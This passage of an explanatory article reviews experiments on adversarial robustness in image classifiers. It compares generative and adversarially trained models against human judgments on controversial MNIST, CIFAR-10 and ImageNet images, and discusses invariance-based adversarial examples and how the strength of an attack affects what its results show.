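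The ranking also depends on the mix of images. About 88% of the test set was controversial, and ABS beats the discriminative networks only when such images form the vast majority. On ordinary digits, ABS came second to last. It labels 99% of those correctly, so its low rank there probably comes from its confidence levels rather than its choice of digit.

### The same test on photographs

The CIFAR-10 experiment used seven models and 60 people, half of whom saw a second, independent set of images. Golan and colleagues replaced ABS with JEM, the energy-based hybrid, which they ran with 20 steps of refinement before each classification.

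| CIFAR-10 model | Controversial images | Ordinary photographs | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM with refinement | 0.351 | 0.827 | 0.434 |
| Same network without the likelihood term | 0.162 | 0.795 | 0.268 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 0.340 | 0.696 | 0.387 |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 0.337 | 0.622 | 0.373 |
| VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.302 |
| Predictive-coding network | 0.208 | 0.812 | 0.274 |
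| Density around stored photographs | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.114 |

JEM did best overall. Its correlation on controversial images was more than twice that of the same architecture trained only to classify, although the refinement steps may account for part of this. But on controversial images alone, JEM and the two adversarially trained networks did not differ significantly. JEM's lead over them comes from ordinary photographs, on which they made more errors. The density model did well on digits but failed on photographs, where distance between pixels is a poor guide to content.

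The instructions may have influenced the ratings by leading people to report shapes they would otherwise have ignored. In pilot runs, some people reported no object in any artificial image. Golan and colleagues therefore told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to rate any such hint at 25% or higher, and offered a bonus for detecting difficult objects.

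In both experiments, every model fell significantly short of the noise ceiling, which is how well the average rating of the other participants predicts each person's ratings. A correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half the variance in a person's ratings, and 0.43 for about a fifth. Some of the remaining variance is disagreement between people, which no model could predict.

These experiments don't directly test the claim about ABS, because the images are not small changes to real digits and the program placed no limit on how far it moved from its starting point. The results show that an image that ABS confidently calls a 7 usually looks like a 7, but not that the closest misclassified image to a given 3 looks like another digit.

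### Adversarial training and people's category boundaries

Optimizing images for adversarially trained discriminative networks can also produce changes that people recognize. On MNIST, controversial images for the L2-trained network showed traces of digits, and people's judgments tended to match the network's classifications. The match was much weaker for the L-infinity-trained network, which fits Schott and colleagues' description of its adversarial examples. In several other studies, including a 2019 paper by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, images optimized for adversarially trained networks had effects that carried over to people. Visible, class-like changes are therefore not unique to generative models.

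In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out that such effects could arise from a partial match between networks and people. They tested whether four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers place the boundaries between categories where people do. They searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, for images that two of the classifiers put in different categories. The resulting 1,008 images all contained object-like forms, unlike many of the images that Golan and colleagues had made pixel by pixel. For each image, ten people chose between the two categories.

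Each of the four classifiers matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images that targeted it. The majority vote of the other participants matched that person's choice at least 85% of the time. Two classifiers that always disagree must average 50% between them, so the useful result is that none of the four stood out from the others. In simulations, a classifier that shared people's preferences matched their choices about 86% of the time.

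The results for 17 other adversarially trained classifiers are easier to interpret because nobody had optimized the images against them. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust classifiers did not match people better. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training fixes the labels only close to real images. They suggest that a generative objective might provide guidance farther away, but nobody has tested generative classifiers in this way on ImageNet.

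The time such a test takes depends on the classifier. The search needs no gradients, but it evaluates up to 11,000 images per run. Stable Diffusion takes about 4 seconds to compare two labels for each image, so one run could take 12 hours, and the 448 initial runs for one pair of classifiers could take more than seven months on one graphics card. An autoregressive classifier would make the test more practical because it needs only one pass per label.

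Studies of face perception suggest caution about early results that favor generative approaches. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) compared six networks on controversial pairs of faces, and the network trained to invert a graphics program matched people's judgments significantly better than the other five. When Guo and colleagues added changes of pose and photorealistic faces, that kind of network only tied with two discriminative ones. On frontal synthetic faces, it still beat two other networks trained on synthetic images, one to identify faces and the other to reconstruct them. The network trained to reconstruct pixels did worst of the three, so the advantage there came from inferring causes such as shape and lighting rather than from generative training as such.

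### Changes that people notice and the classifier ignores

A classifier can also disagree with people by keeping its label when a change to the image alters the true label. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, calls such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. The attacker makes this change within the usual limit on perturbation size. Classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations were more vulnerable to this attack than undefended ones.

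*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* extended the attack to classifiers with proved robustness. If a classifier provably keeps labeling an image as a 3 for every change up to ε, and a smaller change makes the image look like an 8 to people, the classifier is guaranteed to mislabel the changed image as a 3.

The paper traces the problem to "overly-robust" features in standard datasets, which predict the label on ordinary images but stay the same under changes that alter what people see. The rounded version of an MNIST digit is one such feature. An added stroke with a brightness of 0.3 is visible to people but disappears when Binary ABS rounds the image. This is probably why Binary ABS didn't follow people's new label on any of the images at a limit of 0.3.

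Plain ABS, which doesn't round, makes both kinds of error at this limit. Ordinary attacks fooled it on 92% of digits, and when an image had been changed so that people saw a different digit, it agreed with their new label only 14% of the time. Its low robust accuracy is therefore not evidence that it follows human perception closely.

These results also cap the robust accuracy that anyone should want. At a limit of 0.3, the automatic program changed the digit people saw on 21% of test images. A classifier that always agreed with people would change its label on those images too, and a standard robustness test would count each change as an error, so its robust accuracy could not exceed 79%. Yet the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 88% in Schott and colleagues' tests. The 21% comes from only about a hundred images, so it could be off by several points, but a better editing program would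 lower the cap further.

At a limit of 0.4, hand-made edits succeeded on 88% of images, so by the same reasoning the ceiling on robust accuracy is about 12%, far below the 60% reported for Binary ABS. At limits of 0.3 and above, classifiers achieve high robust accuracy partly by ignoring visible changes, so a comparison of MNIST classifiers needs either a smaller limit or people to check the labels of the attacked images.

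### Why the strength of the attack matters

An adversarial example that looks meaningful to people is evidence of robustness only if the attack came close to finding the smallest change that fools the classifier. Suppose a classifier mislabels a 3 when the image moves an L2 distance of 2.3 toward an 8, but also when faint speckling of size 0.5 is added. A strong attack finds the speckling, while a weak one misses it and returns a convincing blend of the two digits at distance 2.3. The weak attack makes the classifier look both more robust and more human-like, so the large distance and the convincing image don't confirm each other.

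The original attacks on deep Bayes were clearly not close to optimal, since one of them failed on most digits even with almost no penalty on distance from the original image. The ambiguous digits are therefore weak evidence about the smallest changes that fool the classifier.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the asymmetrically trained detectors of Yin and colleagues, even though earlier attacks on them had produced visible features of the new class. If following the gradient produces a recognizable dog, the model has learned something about dogs, but an attack with a different objective can still find an image that fools the model without looking like a dog.

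For ABS, the question is still open. The average estimated safe radius is 0.69 and the median size of the attacks is 2.3, so changes much smaller than those attacks could also cause errors. If these errors occur because a wrong class's decoder reconstructs the image better, the images should look like blends of digits. But the search for latent codes can also miss the right class's best reconstruction, and an image that exploits this failure need not resemble another digit. Testing the original claim would require attacking ABS with exact gradients and many restarts, then asking people to label the images with the smallest successful changes, alongside images changed by the same amount to attack an L2-trained network.
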